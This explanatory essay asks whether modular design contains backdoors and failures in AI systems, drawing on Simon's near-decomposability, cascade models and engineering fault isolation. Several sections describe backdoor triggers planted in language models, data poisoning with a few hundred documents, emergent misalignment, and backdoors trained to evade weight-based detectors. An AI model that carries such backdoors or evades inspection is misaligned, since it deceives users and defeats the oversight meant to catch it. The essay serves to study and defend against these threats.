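# Does modular architecture contain backdoors and failures in AI systems?

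## What does it mean to contain a failure in an AI system?

A modular system consists of parts, called modules, whose elements interact strongly with each other and weakly with everything outside. Containing a failure means keeping its effects within the module where it began. Shipbuilders divide a hull into watertight compartments so that one hole does not sink the ship, and electricians divide a house's wiring into circuits so that a short in the kitchen does not turn off the bedroom lights. Many AI systems now consist of parts too, and these can fail by accident or because somebody has tampered with them. The question is how much of the damage the divisions between the parts contain.

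Coupling is how strongly a change in one module changes another, and an interface is the channel through which one module affects another. Modules with no coupling would be separate systems, so the interesting case is the near-decomposable system, in which modules are still linked to each other, but much more weakly than the parts within each module are.

### Layers, the residual stream and training

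A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. Each layer takes in a list (the activations), multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on the result.

Large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, mostly use a design called the transformer. Its layers all work on a shared running vector, the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. If $x_l$ is the stream before layer $l$ and $f_l$ is what that layer computes, then

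$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l),$$

so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original input and everything that earlier layers wrote.

Training sets a network's weights. The network makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and the training algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Pre-training does this on a very large, general dataset. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more specialised dataset and may adjust all or only some of the weights.

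### What can go wrong

Computer engineers' vocabulary for describing failures predates language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault (the cause), an error (the part of the system's state that the fault has made wrong) and a failure (the moment when the service users receive goes wrong). A fault can lie dormant for years until a particular input, the "activation pattern", triggers it.

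A backdoor is a dormant fault that someone deliberately implants in a model. It changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. Khilar (2026) gives a small example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A language model is trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user. The trained model corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees if the question begins with that phrase. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. In Khilar's experiments, a working backdoor has a success rate close to 1.00, while accuracy on ordinary questions remains unchanged at about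 0.88.

Poisoning is the planting of harmful behaviour by tampering with training data or with a component. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a few documents pairing a trigger with random text. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise; 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens. (Whether so few would suffice for larger models or more harmful behaviour is less clear.)

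An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err by exploiting weaknesses that ordinary training left in it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions altered stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs. A backdoor also relies on a signal in the input, but the attacker must first prepare the model to respond to it.

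The last item is the corrupted feature. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents something recognisable, such as a language, a topic or a tone of voice. Bad training or tampering can corrupt a feature by making it take the wrong value or drive the wrong behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models that gave malicious answers to a wide range of questions after fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain. They compared activations before and after the fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled this behaviour more strongly than any other feature.

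### What counts as a module

People who ask whether modularity contains failures may have quite different objects in mind:

- Groups of neurons that form in training. Nobody designs these. A network trained as a single piece may still end up with clusters of neurons that connect densely to each other and sparsely to the rest, though how far real networks do so is a matter for measurement.
- Experts. An expert is a sub-network that the model uses for only some inputs, and a component called the router chooses which experts to use.
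- Adapters. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the behaviour of a frozen model. The most common form, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536 numbers.
- Separately trained pipeline components, such as a speech recogniser whose transcript goes to a translation model, or a search system that fetches documents for a chatbot.
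- Whole agents, meaning programs that receive information, take actions of their own in pursuit of a goal that someone else has set, and may pass messages to other agents.

An interface can be a vector of thousands of numbers between two layers or a paragraph of English between two agents. A system described as modular also usually has parts that are not modules. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes modules from the routing function, which controls the flow of information to them, and the aggregation function, which combines their outputs. It also allows for fully shared parameters in the same network. A fault in any of these common parts is outside the modules, so no module boundary contains it.

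### Four properties that come apart

People often conflate four properties when they make claims about modularity and safety. Localization means that the parameters or activations that carry a fault lie in a small, identifiable part of the system. Containment concerns how far the fault's effects spread. Detectability is whether an inspector can find the fault, and removability is whether anyone can remove it without severely damaging the rest of the system.

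A hypothetical case shows why localizing a failure does not imply containing it. Suppose a bank answers customers' letters with a frozen language model of 32 layers, and has bought an adapter, attached to layer 4, that makes the model write in the bank's house style. Someone has tampered with the adapter so that it adds an extra vector $v$ to the residual stream when a letter contains a certain reference number. Layers 5 to 32 then receive $x + v$ instead of $x$, and every reply to such a letter is wrong throughout, including its figures, tone and advice. The backdoor is perfectly localized, since all of it is in one small file. It is not contained at all, because its effects spread through 28 layers that nobody tampered with and that are working as designed.

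The bad behaviour in the bank's adapter is hard to detect, because testers who do not know the reference number see an adapter that works well. It looks very easy to remove, since the bank can delete the adapter file, although it would also lose the house style. But if the bank has since fine-tuned the whole model with the adapter attached, other weights may have picked up the bad behaviour, and deleting the file may no longer be enough.

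Real models show the same separations. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested how models wrote shell commands after poisoned pre-training and the usual later stages of training. The models produced the attacker's output on 0.0% of clean prompts. Their capabilities also matched those of an unpoisoned model at each stage. An evaluator using only clean prompts would have found no evidence of the backdoor.

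Finding a fault does not guarantee removing it. Khilar built a detector that reads a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, its top-ranked candidate, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, was a piece of the real trigger. Yet when Khilar restored all the weights that the detector reads to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The detector had found a trace of the backdoor, but the remaining weights were enough to produce the behaviour.

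### Three times at which a fault can spread

A fault can spread during training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it also behaved badly in a range of ways unrelated to code. The fault spread because the training algorithm changed weights that the model also uses for other topics, not because a signal passed between components of a running system.

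Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, traced this kind of spread in one 14-billion-parameter model to a few directions in its 5,120-dimensional residual stream that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas blocking random directions made no difference. However, it also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Three attempts to edit the weights afterwards left the bad disposition in place. The fault was therefore localized in a sense, but it was not contained, and it was hard to remove once fine-tuning was over. These results may not carry over to other models.

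By propagation, engineers usually mean the spread of errors while a system runs. Avižienis and colleagues explain that an error inside component A does not affect component B until it reaches the interface through which A serves B. A's output is then wrong, which is an external fault for B and may cause errors there that spread to other components in the same way. Many errors never reach the interface because the system overwrites the bad value or never needs it. Language models make it harder to control what crosses the interface because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, they receive data and instructions through the same channel. One component can therefore follow instructions contained in a document that another component fetched.

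Finally, a fault can spread when someone reuses a part elsewhere. Developers share adapters through public hubs, and the library paper *Adapters* (2023) lists the option of using a trained adapter as the starting point for further fine-tuning as a benefit of modularity. Developers also reuse whole models this way, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted through later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Isolating a faulty module from the rest of the original system does not prevent this kind of spread, because every product that incorporates a copy of the module also receives the fault.

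### Accidents and adversaries

No one directs an accidental fault, such as a drifting sensor, a wrong label or a model misreading a sentence. Where the error goes next depends on the structure of the system and on chance, so it makes sense to measure containment by counting the errors an interface stops. If it stops 99 of 100 observed errors, it will probably stop most of the next hundred.

Even so, such counts are misleading when the parts are less independent than they look. Avižienis and colleagues note that faults with a common cause tend to produce similar errors, which result in what they call common-mode failures. For example, five copies of one model that check each other's work can all miss the same mistake.

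The count means much less against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, because that attacker will look for the one error in a hundred that gets through. Khilar's detector found the trigger in all 14 backdoors that had been made without the detector in mind. Khilar then trained eight backdoored models to evade it, and it named the trigger in none of them, although the attack success rate was 1.00 and accuracy on clean questions had not changed. Khilar also cites cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who writes the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. An attacker who can only poison the fine-tuning data may have less freedom.

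### The case for modules and the case against

The argument for modularity is that a small part with a defined job is easier to inspect than a whole network, and its owner can replace it, or shut it off in an emergency, while the rest keeps working. Modules also allow ablation, which means switching off or replacing a part to see what depends on it. Herbert Simon's account of near-decomposable systems implies that weak links between modules slow the spread of a disturbance. Modules that share a channel may still be able to keep their signals apart. Elhage and colleagues observe that a transformer's attention heads, which move information between tokens, can write to entirely separate subspaces of the residual stream and so not interact.

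The case against containment is that the parts of an AI system share too much. Every layer of a transformer can read the residual stream, and what one layer adds to it persists unless another deletes it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which leaves little room for separate channels between particular layers. Modules can also share training. When one training run adjusts all the modules together, a fault can develop in several of them at once, and modules that start from the same pre-trained model inherit its faults. Two agents built on a backdoored model may both respond to the trigger even if they never exchange a message.

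## Why would weak coupling limit how far a disturbance travels?

The idea that weak links protect a system owes much to Herbert Simon, who worked on organisations, economics and early artificial intelligence. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tried to explain why so many complex systems, from cells to business firms, are made of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. His explanation begins with a story about two watchmakers.

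### The watchmakers

Hora and Tempus are watchmakers whose customers often phone them while they work. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer a call, the whole watch falls apart. Hora builds small assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger assembly, and joins ten larger assemblies into a watch. Each finished assembly holds together, so when Hora answers a call, only the assembly in progress falls apart.

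Simon supposes that the chance of a call while either watchmaker adds a part is one in a hundred. Tempus then gets through all 1,000 parts only 44 times in a million attempts, and each failure wastes about 100 parts' worth of work. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but succeeds nine times out of ten and loses only about five parts' worth of work to a call. Simon multiplies the ratios:

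$$\frac{1}{111}\times\frac{100}{5}\times\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.99^{1000}}\approx 4{,}000,$$

so Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. This is a little generous to Hora, because the formula charges five parts' work even for attempts that succeed. If we count every part that each watchmaker puts in place, Tempus needs about 2.3 million per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of roughly 2,000. The advantage is enormous either way.

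But the advantage of building in stages is that it saves work, because a telephone call can undo only the assembly Hora hasn't finished. If he fits a bent gear into one of the small assemblies, the finished watch will still keep bad time, although building it in stages may make the repair quicker. To understand how a fault spreads through a system that is already running, we need a different part of Simon's paper.

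### Near-decomposability

Simon imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature throughout.

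We can write the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a table, or matrix, with each room's cubicles listed together. The large numbers then all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. The numbers outside the blocks are zero or small, and Simon uses ε for their upper limit. A matrix of this form is nearly decomposable, and so is any system it describes.

Ando and Simon (1961) had already worked out the mathematics in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. As the links between modules approach zero, the system behaves like two simpler systems combined. The first, which governs the short run, is a set of independent modules, so each module behaves almost as if the others did not exist. The second, which governs the long run, has a single variable for each module, such as the average temperature of a room, so each module responds only to the others' aggregates.

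Suppose, for example, that two adjacent rooms have two cubicles each. In each time step, the warmer cubicle in a room cools by 40% of the temperature difference between the two, and the other warms by the same amount. Between cubicles that face each other across the wall, the figure is 1%. If one cubicle starts 40 degrees above the rest, then after five steps both cubicles in its room are 19 degrees above the others' starting temperature, and both cubicles next door are 1 degree above it. After 100 steps, the figures are 11.3 and 8.7 degrees. A thermometer in the unheated room can show that the other room was hot, but after the first few steps it cannot show which cubicle the heat came from.

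If faults behaved like heat, they would reach a module's neighbours late, weakened and with their details averaged out. The delay would give an operator time to notice the problem and shut off the module. The averaging would also defeat an attack that depended on delivering a precise pattern to a distant part of the system.

### The same weak link can contain a shock or delay it

Many disturbances fade by themselves, unlike heat in a perfectly insulated building. Whether a disturbance fades matters as much to how far it travels as the strength of the links.

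Let $x(t)$ be a pair of numbers, the size of the disturbance in module A and in module B at time $t$, and let

$$x(t+1)=Wx(t),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a damped pair of modules, A and B, each module keeps half of its own disturbance at each step and picks up 5% of the other's. If a shock of size 1 hits A at the start, the disturbance in B after $t$ steps is $(0.55^t-0.45^t)/2$. This is 0.05 after both the first and second steps, then shrinks towards zero.

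Changing the 0.5s to 0.95 and leaving the links at 0.05 gives a persistent pair, in which the disturbance in B is $(1-0.9^t)/2$ and keeps rising towards 0.5.

| Steps after the shock | Disturbance in B, damped pair | Disturbance in B, persistent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.326 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.497 |

The first step alone does not distinguish the two pairs. The ratio of outside to inside links is misleading, since it is about 5% in the persistent pair and 10% in the damped pair. The persistent pair therefore looks more modular, even though half of the shock ends up in B.

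How far a disturbance travels depends on how quickly it fades compared with how quickly it leaks into other modules. In the damped pair, A's disturbance halves at each step while only a twentieth of it crosses to B. In the persistent pair nothing fades, so everything that A loses goes to B, and the weak link only delays the shock. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, later related the accuracy of Simon and Ando's approximation both to the maximum coupling between modules and to properties of the modules themselves, including how hard each is to decompose further.

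A module that misbehaves continually is better modeled as a shock of size 1 at every step. In the damped pair, A's disturbance then settles at 2.02 and B's at 0.20, and B's is never more than a tenth of A's. In the persistent pair, both disturbances grow without limit.

### When a weak signal sets off a full-sized failure

Both pairs are linear, meaning that doubling the shock doubles its effect everywhere. Suppose instead that B is unaffected by any disturbance up to 0.04 but fails completely, with a disturbance of 1, above that level. In the damped pair, B receives 0.05, so it now fails as badly as A did, even though that pair seemed to contain the shock.

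This can repeat along a row of ten such modules, each with a link of 0.05 to the next. If the modules were linear, a shock would shrink twentyfold at each boundary, to one part in 8,000 after three. But with thresholds of 0.04, each failed module sends 0.05 to its neighbour, which is enough to make it fail too, so the tenth module fails as badly as the first.

Thresholds can also protect a system. If B tolerated anything up to 0.06, the shock would have no effect on B, which is a better result than in the linear pair. Halving the link to 0.025 would do the same with the original threshold of 0.04, and B would then fail only if the shock exceeded 1.6. That is a real improvement if shocks are accidents and large ones are rare, but much less of one if somebody chooses the size of the shock.

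Modules in AI systems often interact by sending messages, and the size of a message is a poor guide to its consequences. Suppose a bank's fraud checker sends its payment program only one bit for each transfer, 1 for "approve" and 0 for "block". If the checker wrongly approves a transfer of two million pounds, the payment program sends the full amount, despite the narrow channel between them.

Simon's paper contains a similar case from biology. The physicist W. M. Elsasser had argued that the fine structure of molecules would eventually influence a cell's behaviour at every level. Simon replied that the details governing an organism's slow development can be separated from those governing its rapid metabolism. That is a good answer to the claim that every detail matters, but some details could still matter a great deal. DNA is an obvious candidate. Simon compares it to a computer program,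 and one wrong instruction may make a program do something entirely different from what its author intended.

So the strength of a link limits how large a signal can be when it arrives, but not how strongly the receiving part can respond to it. Nonlinearity does not always invalidate the theory. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, obtained long-run results similar to Simon and Ando's for one kind of nonlinear economic system. But a receiver with a sharp threshold needs a separate analysis.

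### Springtails and seaweed

According to a commentary in *Science* (Sales-Pardo, 2017), ecologists began to speculate in the 1970s that modular systems contain disturbances better, but they lacked experimental evidence for decades. A team led by Luis Gilarranz supplied some using springtails, tiny arthropods that live in soil.

*Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the design. Hundreds of springtails lived in a network of small patches and could move freely between them. The patches formed modules, with many connections inside each module and few between modules. The researchers removed most of the animals from one patch and used image recognition to track the numbers everywhere else. They then compared patches that were the same number of steps from the disturbed one, so distance alone could not explain any difference. Patches in the disturbed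 patch's module had fewer animals than patches in other modules.

The 2014 results showed no relation between modularity and the total number of animals, which suggests that this protection did not reduce the population. But the full study, published in *Science* in 2017, included a mathematical model in which more modular networks supported smaller populations when nothing disturbed them. Even a small local disturbance was enough for the buffering to make up for this loss.

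Another springtail study, *Spread of networked populations is determined by the interplay between dispersal behavior* (2023), compared regular lattices with networks in which some or all of the links had been randomly rewired. Algebraic connectivity, a single number for the whole network, predicted how populations spread in both the model and the experiment. Roughly, it is low when only a few weak links hold the network together. For the persistent pair above it is 0.1, which equals the share of the remaining difference between A and B that disappears at each step.

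Springtails breed, so a depleted patch can recover, much like the damped pair. In *Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks*, Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues (2025) tested a disturbance that grows instead. They used three networks of seaweed on the shore, each with three modules, in which corridors of thinned seaweed connected plots of intact canopy. They cleared four plots in one module so that algal turf, a low mat of competing algae, could establish itself and spread along the corridors. The turf invaded mainly the untouched plots in the same module. In a model of the system, modular networks also resisted the turf better than random ones. But because turf spreads by growing, one would expect this pattern early on even if the boundaries between modules only slowed it down.

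In each of these experiments, a quantity of something spreads, and none of the organisms was looking for a way through. The experiments are good evidence that sparse connections hold back this kind of disturbance, but they provide little evidence that such connections would hold back messages or attackers.

### Cascades between linked networks

In a power grid, a line or transformer whose load passes a threshold drops out and pushes its load onto others. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2012) uses a simplified model called a sandpile to study how such failures move between two networks.

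Grains of load fall on randomly chosen nodes. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may topple its neighbours. In the main simulation, each network had 2,000 nodes, and every node had three links within its own network and a probability $p$ of having one link to the other network. One grain in a hundred vanished on the way, which stopped load from building up for ever. The researchers dropped two million grains and counted the large cascades, those that toppled more than half of a network.

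A large cascade in a given network was least likely when $p$ was about 0.075, not zero. The probability fell by 70% as $p$ rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, then increased again at higher values.

The fall happens because a neighbouring network can absorb load. In an isolated network, each toppling causes one further toppling on average, which is just enough to keep a cascade going and lets a few become enormous. With $p$ at 0.075, each toppling causes on average about 0.98 further topplings in the same network and 0.02 in the neighbour. That small diversion is enough to make many cascades die out. But with more links, more cascades that start in the neighbour spread into the first network.

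Adding links between the networks also had drawbacks. Small cascades became steadily more common, so a network would do best alone if only those mattered. The largest cascades across the two networks combined also grew, mainly because each new link let the system hold more load. When the researchers rewired existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest cascades hardly grew. The best amount of linkage also differed between networks of different capacity. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the smaller-capacity network did best with $p$ at about 0.05 and the larger with $p$ at about 0.3.

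Which nodes the links join also matters. *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks* used the same sandpile model on networks with a few very well-connected hubs. Large cascades were significantly reduced only when three conditions were all met, one of which was that hubs in one network were linked to hubs in the other.

It would be a mistake to conclude that AI modules need a moderate amount of coupling for their own safety. A node that sheds load no longer carries it, so a link to a neighbour brings relief. An AI module that sends a wrong answer to another module still has the wrong answer, and now both have it. The benefit in the sandpile model depends on load moving from place to place, whereas errors get copied. (Links that let one module check another's work can of course be useful, but for a different reason.)

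Epidemics are a closer comparison. In *Modeling Interdependent Networks as Random Graphs*, D'Souza, Brummitt and Leicht (2014) note that relatively few links between networks are enough to connect the whole. This helps with communication and supplying resources, but it is dangerous if a disease gets in. A disease that reproduces in each new host needs to cross between networks only once, as would a harmful instruction that agents repeat to each other.

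### Which assumptions hold in trained networks

Near-decomposability requires most links between modules to be weak. When Simon applied the idea to the economy, he had to make an exception for consumption, treating it as a special subsystem with strong links to most of the rest, because most industries trade heavily with only a few others but consumers buy from nearly all of them. The residual stream plays a similar role in a transformer, since all the layers share it. So a pipeline of separately trained components, or a set of agents with restricted channels between them, is a better candidate for Simon's theory than the layers of a single model.

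Disturbances in the residual stream do not automatically fade either. The stream keeps 100% of a disturbance at each step unless a later layer cancels it, compared with 95% for the persistent pair in the two-module example. A single pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, so a slow leak may not have time to do much harm. But a language model writes a long answer by feeding each token back in as input, and an agent may run for days, so slowing the leak gives much less protection in these cases.

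The theory also takes the matrix of links as given, but training changes it, as it did when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their models on insecure code. Simon and Ando's result doesn't imply that modules weakly linked before training will stay weakly linked afterwards.

Language models seem to respond nonlinearly, with something like thresholds. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two different prompts after a model's first layer and moved gradually from one to the other. With dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Models with random weights responded almost linearly. The jump became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models, up to the 7 billion parameters tested. The researchers saw similar results in most other model families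 they tested, but not in Gemma.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later did find such flat regions in a Gemma model and five other models. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, they disturbed the residual stream at an early layer and measured the change near the end of the network. Small disturbances had little effect, which means that later layers absorb some noise, and this helps containment. How much they absorb depends on the direction of the disturbance. On one measure of the change in output, the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive.

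The researchers then compared directions that stand for a concept, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two such directions, and found that the model was more sensitive to the pure ones. The exponent they report for these directions, about 2.3, implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only roughly 5% larger to have the same effect. With random directions, the model was no more sensitive to single directions than to mixtures of two.

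These results make it risky to test a boundary with random noise alone. Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha (2015) suggest a better starting point in *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems*. Their method defines modules by looking for the grouping of a system's variables in which disturbances spread quickly within groups and slowly between them. The result still depends on which disturbances one tries. A boundary that stops a thousand random disturbances may let through a much smaller one in a direction that the next module responds to, and an attacker may be able to search for that direction.

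## What makes fault isolation work in engineering?

A near-decomposable system slows the spread of disturbances because the links between its parts are weak. When engineers need more protection, they build a barrier and decide in advance what may cross it.

Engineers plan fault isolation around fault containment regions, which are sets of components that keep working correctly regardless of any fault outside them. Two computers with their own power supplies, clocks and memory can be separate regions, because a short circuit in one does not stop the other. If two programs can write to the same memory, they belong to one region, since either can corrupt the other.

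The definition doesn't cover wrong data that arrives over an intended connection. A broken altimeter cannot damage an autopilot in another region, but the autopilot will still fly at the wrong height if it uses the reading. Designers therefore also need to check the data, for example by comparing readings from three altimeters and using the middle one.

### Bulkheads

A ship's bulkheads are the steel walls between its watertight compartments. In 1879 the liner *Arizona* ran head-on into an iceberg, which crushed its bow, but the forward bulkhead held and the ship reached harbour in Newfoundland. A bulkhead holds back water without any action by the crew, except that they have to close any doors in it.

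Water can still get through open doors and over bulkheads that don't reach a watertight deck. The *Titanic* could float with its first four compartments flooded, but the iceberg it hit in 1912 opened more than four. As the bow sank, water spilled over the bulkheads into compartments that the iceberg had not touched.

### Memory protection and microkernels

An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls the hardware and can change anything in memory. Most kernels contain the drivers, which operate devices such as disks and network cards. Tanenbaum's *The Design of a Highly Dependable Operating System* reports that drivers make up about 70% of the code, and that Linux drivers have three to seven times as many bugs as the rest of the kernel. Any of those bugs can crash the whole computer.

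MINIX 3, an operating system developed by Tanenbaum's group, has a microkernel, a small kernel (about 9,000 lines of code) with almost everything else running outside it. Each driver is a separate program. A circuit called the memory management unit (MMU) checks every memory address a program uses against tables that only the kernel can change. If a driver needs to write to the file server's memory, the file server first lists the exact bytes the driver may write to. The driver then asks the kernel to copy the data, and the kernel checks the list before copying it.

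*MINIX 3* (Tanenbaum, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2010) describes a system in which a program called the reincarnation server monitors the drivers and replaces any that fail with a fresh copy.

To test the design, the researchers altered the machine code of drivers, for example by changing the address an instruction read from or the condition that ended a loop. They made 100 changes at a time, waited a second, and made 100 more if the driver was still running. According to Tanenbaum, they injected 800,000 faults into each of three drivers, and the drivers crashed 18,038 times, but the operating system never crashed. Herder, Bos and colleagues (2009) report 3.4 million faults in four Ethernet drivers. The system again never crashed, though it hung once, apparently because of buggy hardware.

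None of 18,038 driver crashes brought down the system, so the chance that a driver crash of this kind does so is probably below one in 6,000. But the faults behind these crashes were random, so the estimate may not hold for faults chosen by an attacker.

*Failure Resilience for Device Drivers* (Herder, 2007) describes a smaller test in which about 12,500 random faults caused 347 driver crashes. In 226 crashes, the driver detected an internal inconsistency and stopped itself. In 109, the processor or the MMU caught an illegal operation, and in the other 12, the driver stopped sending its regular "still running" signal. Restarting the driver worked every time in an emulator and 99% of the time on real hardware, where the device sometimes needed a lower-level reset.

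Some faults still escape isolation. A device that writes directly to memory bypasses the MMU, unless the computer has a second unit that checks memory access by devices. A driver can also return wrong data without crashing, in which case the system restarts it only if another component reports a problem. Restarting a failed component also erases its internal state. That hardly matters for a network driver, because the usual network protocol resends lost data, but in 2010 MINIX 3 still could not smoothly recover components with a lot of internal state, such as the file system.

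### Privilege separation

Privilege separation divides one program into a part with almost no rights and a smaller part that keeps the dangerous ones. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Until then, the part of OpenSSH that handled a connection kept superuser rights throughout, so one exploitable bug could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

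In the new design, an unprivileged process handles all the network traffic and can access only an empty directory until the user has logged in. To do anything that requires special rights, such as checking a password, it sends a request to a second process, the monitor. The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, depending on the stage of the login, and accepts some of them only once. It shuts down if it receives any other request. The unprivileged process never receives the server's private key and can only request signatures from the monitor. The operating system keeps the two processes apart, so an attacker who controls the unprivileged one cannot simply take over the monitor.

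After the split, 68% of OpenSSH's code, counting third-party libraries, ran without special rights. The researchers reviewed earlier bugs that had given attackers superuser rights and concluded that the split would have contained them all, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. The split also contained two bugs discovered only after they had built it. This is better evidence, because they could not have designed around bugs they didn't know about.

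An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can still use up processing time, connect to local machines that trust the computer, or send the monitor malformed requests to look for a bug in it. Once a user has logged in, the process has all of that user's rights, so a bug at that stage exposes the user's files.

### Partitioning in aircraft

Aircraft designers traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust), its own computer system. Newer designs save weight, power and money by running several functions on a shared system, so designers have to recreate the isolation that separate systems provided. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) proposes the standard that a shared system should contain faults as well as if each function had its own processor and dedicated communication lines.

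Fault isolation requires barriers in both space and time. Partitioning in space prevents one function from changing another's software or private data, or from commanding another's devices. According to Rushby, the Phobos I spacecraft failed because it lacked such a barrier and a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. Partitioning in time guarantees each function its turn on the processor. Otherwise, a function stuck in a loop could stop all the others, even without touching their memory.

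The kernel enforces these rules, using the MMU to protect memory. If a function can finish its work within each turn, the kernel can also start it from a known state every time instead of restoring the state it stopped in.

Partitioning also makes safety certification cheaper. If a fault in the weather radar's software could spread to the autopilot, the radar's software would have to meet the autopilot's stricter standard.

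These barriers don't protect functions from a failure of the processor they share, so critical functions run on several processors at once. The barriers also let through the messages that functions are supposed to exchange, even when those messages are wrong. And the MMU can fail. Rushby points out that one flipped bit in its tables could repeatedly direct one function's memory accesses into another's memory. He would prefer a much simpler unit than those in ordinary processors.

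### What the working cases have in common

The part that each of these barriers confines cannot alter the barrier. Floodwater cannot move a bulkhead, a driver cannot edit the MMU's tables, and OpenSSH's network process cannot add to the list of requests that the monitor accepts. A program that checks itself offers much weaker protection, because the fault may disable the checks.

The interface also has to be narrow enough to check. OpenSSH's monitor can check every request because there are only a few kinds, each allowed only at certain stages of a login. But such checks don't catch every fault. The MINIX kernel, for example, can confirm that a driver is writing to the right hundred bytes, but not that the data is correct.

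For fault isolation to work, the parts need to fail independently, or nearly so, because a barrier is of little use if the same cause produces failures on both sides of it. The *Titanic* was designed to stay afloat with several compartments flooded, but one iceberg opened too many at once.

Recovery requires a clean state to restart from. Herder explains that restarting a driver often cures faults caused by rare timing problems or by errors that build up over time, since a fresh copy doesn't have them. But if the stored copy contains the fault, restarting brings it back. A backdoor in a model's weights is this kind of fault, so reloading the same weights doesn't remove it.

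### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Independence is probably the easiest of these conditions to assume and the hardest to verify. N-version programming is meant to achieve it by having several people write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer, which works as long as most of them don't fail at the same time.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on one million random test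 cases. They compared its 241 results per case with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But on 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, and on two of those cases eight did. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of version $i$ and the versions fail independently, the expected number of cases with two or more failures is

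$$10^6\left(1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)\right)\approx 127.$$

The product after the first minus sign is the chance that no version fails on a given case, and the sum is the chance that exactly one fails. Coincident failures were therefore about ten times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently.

Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not think the specification was at fault.

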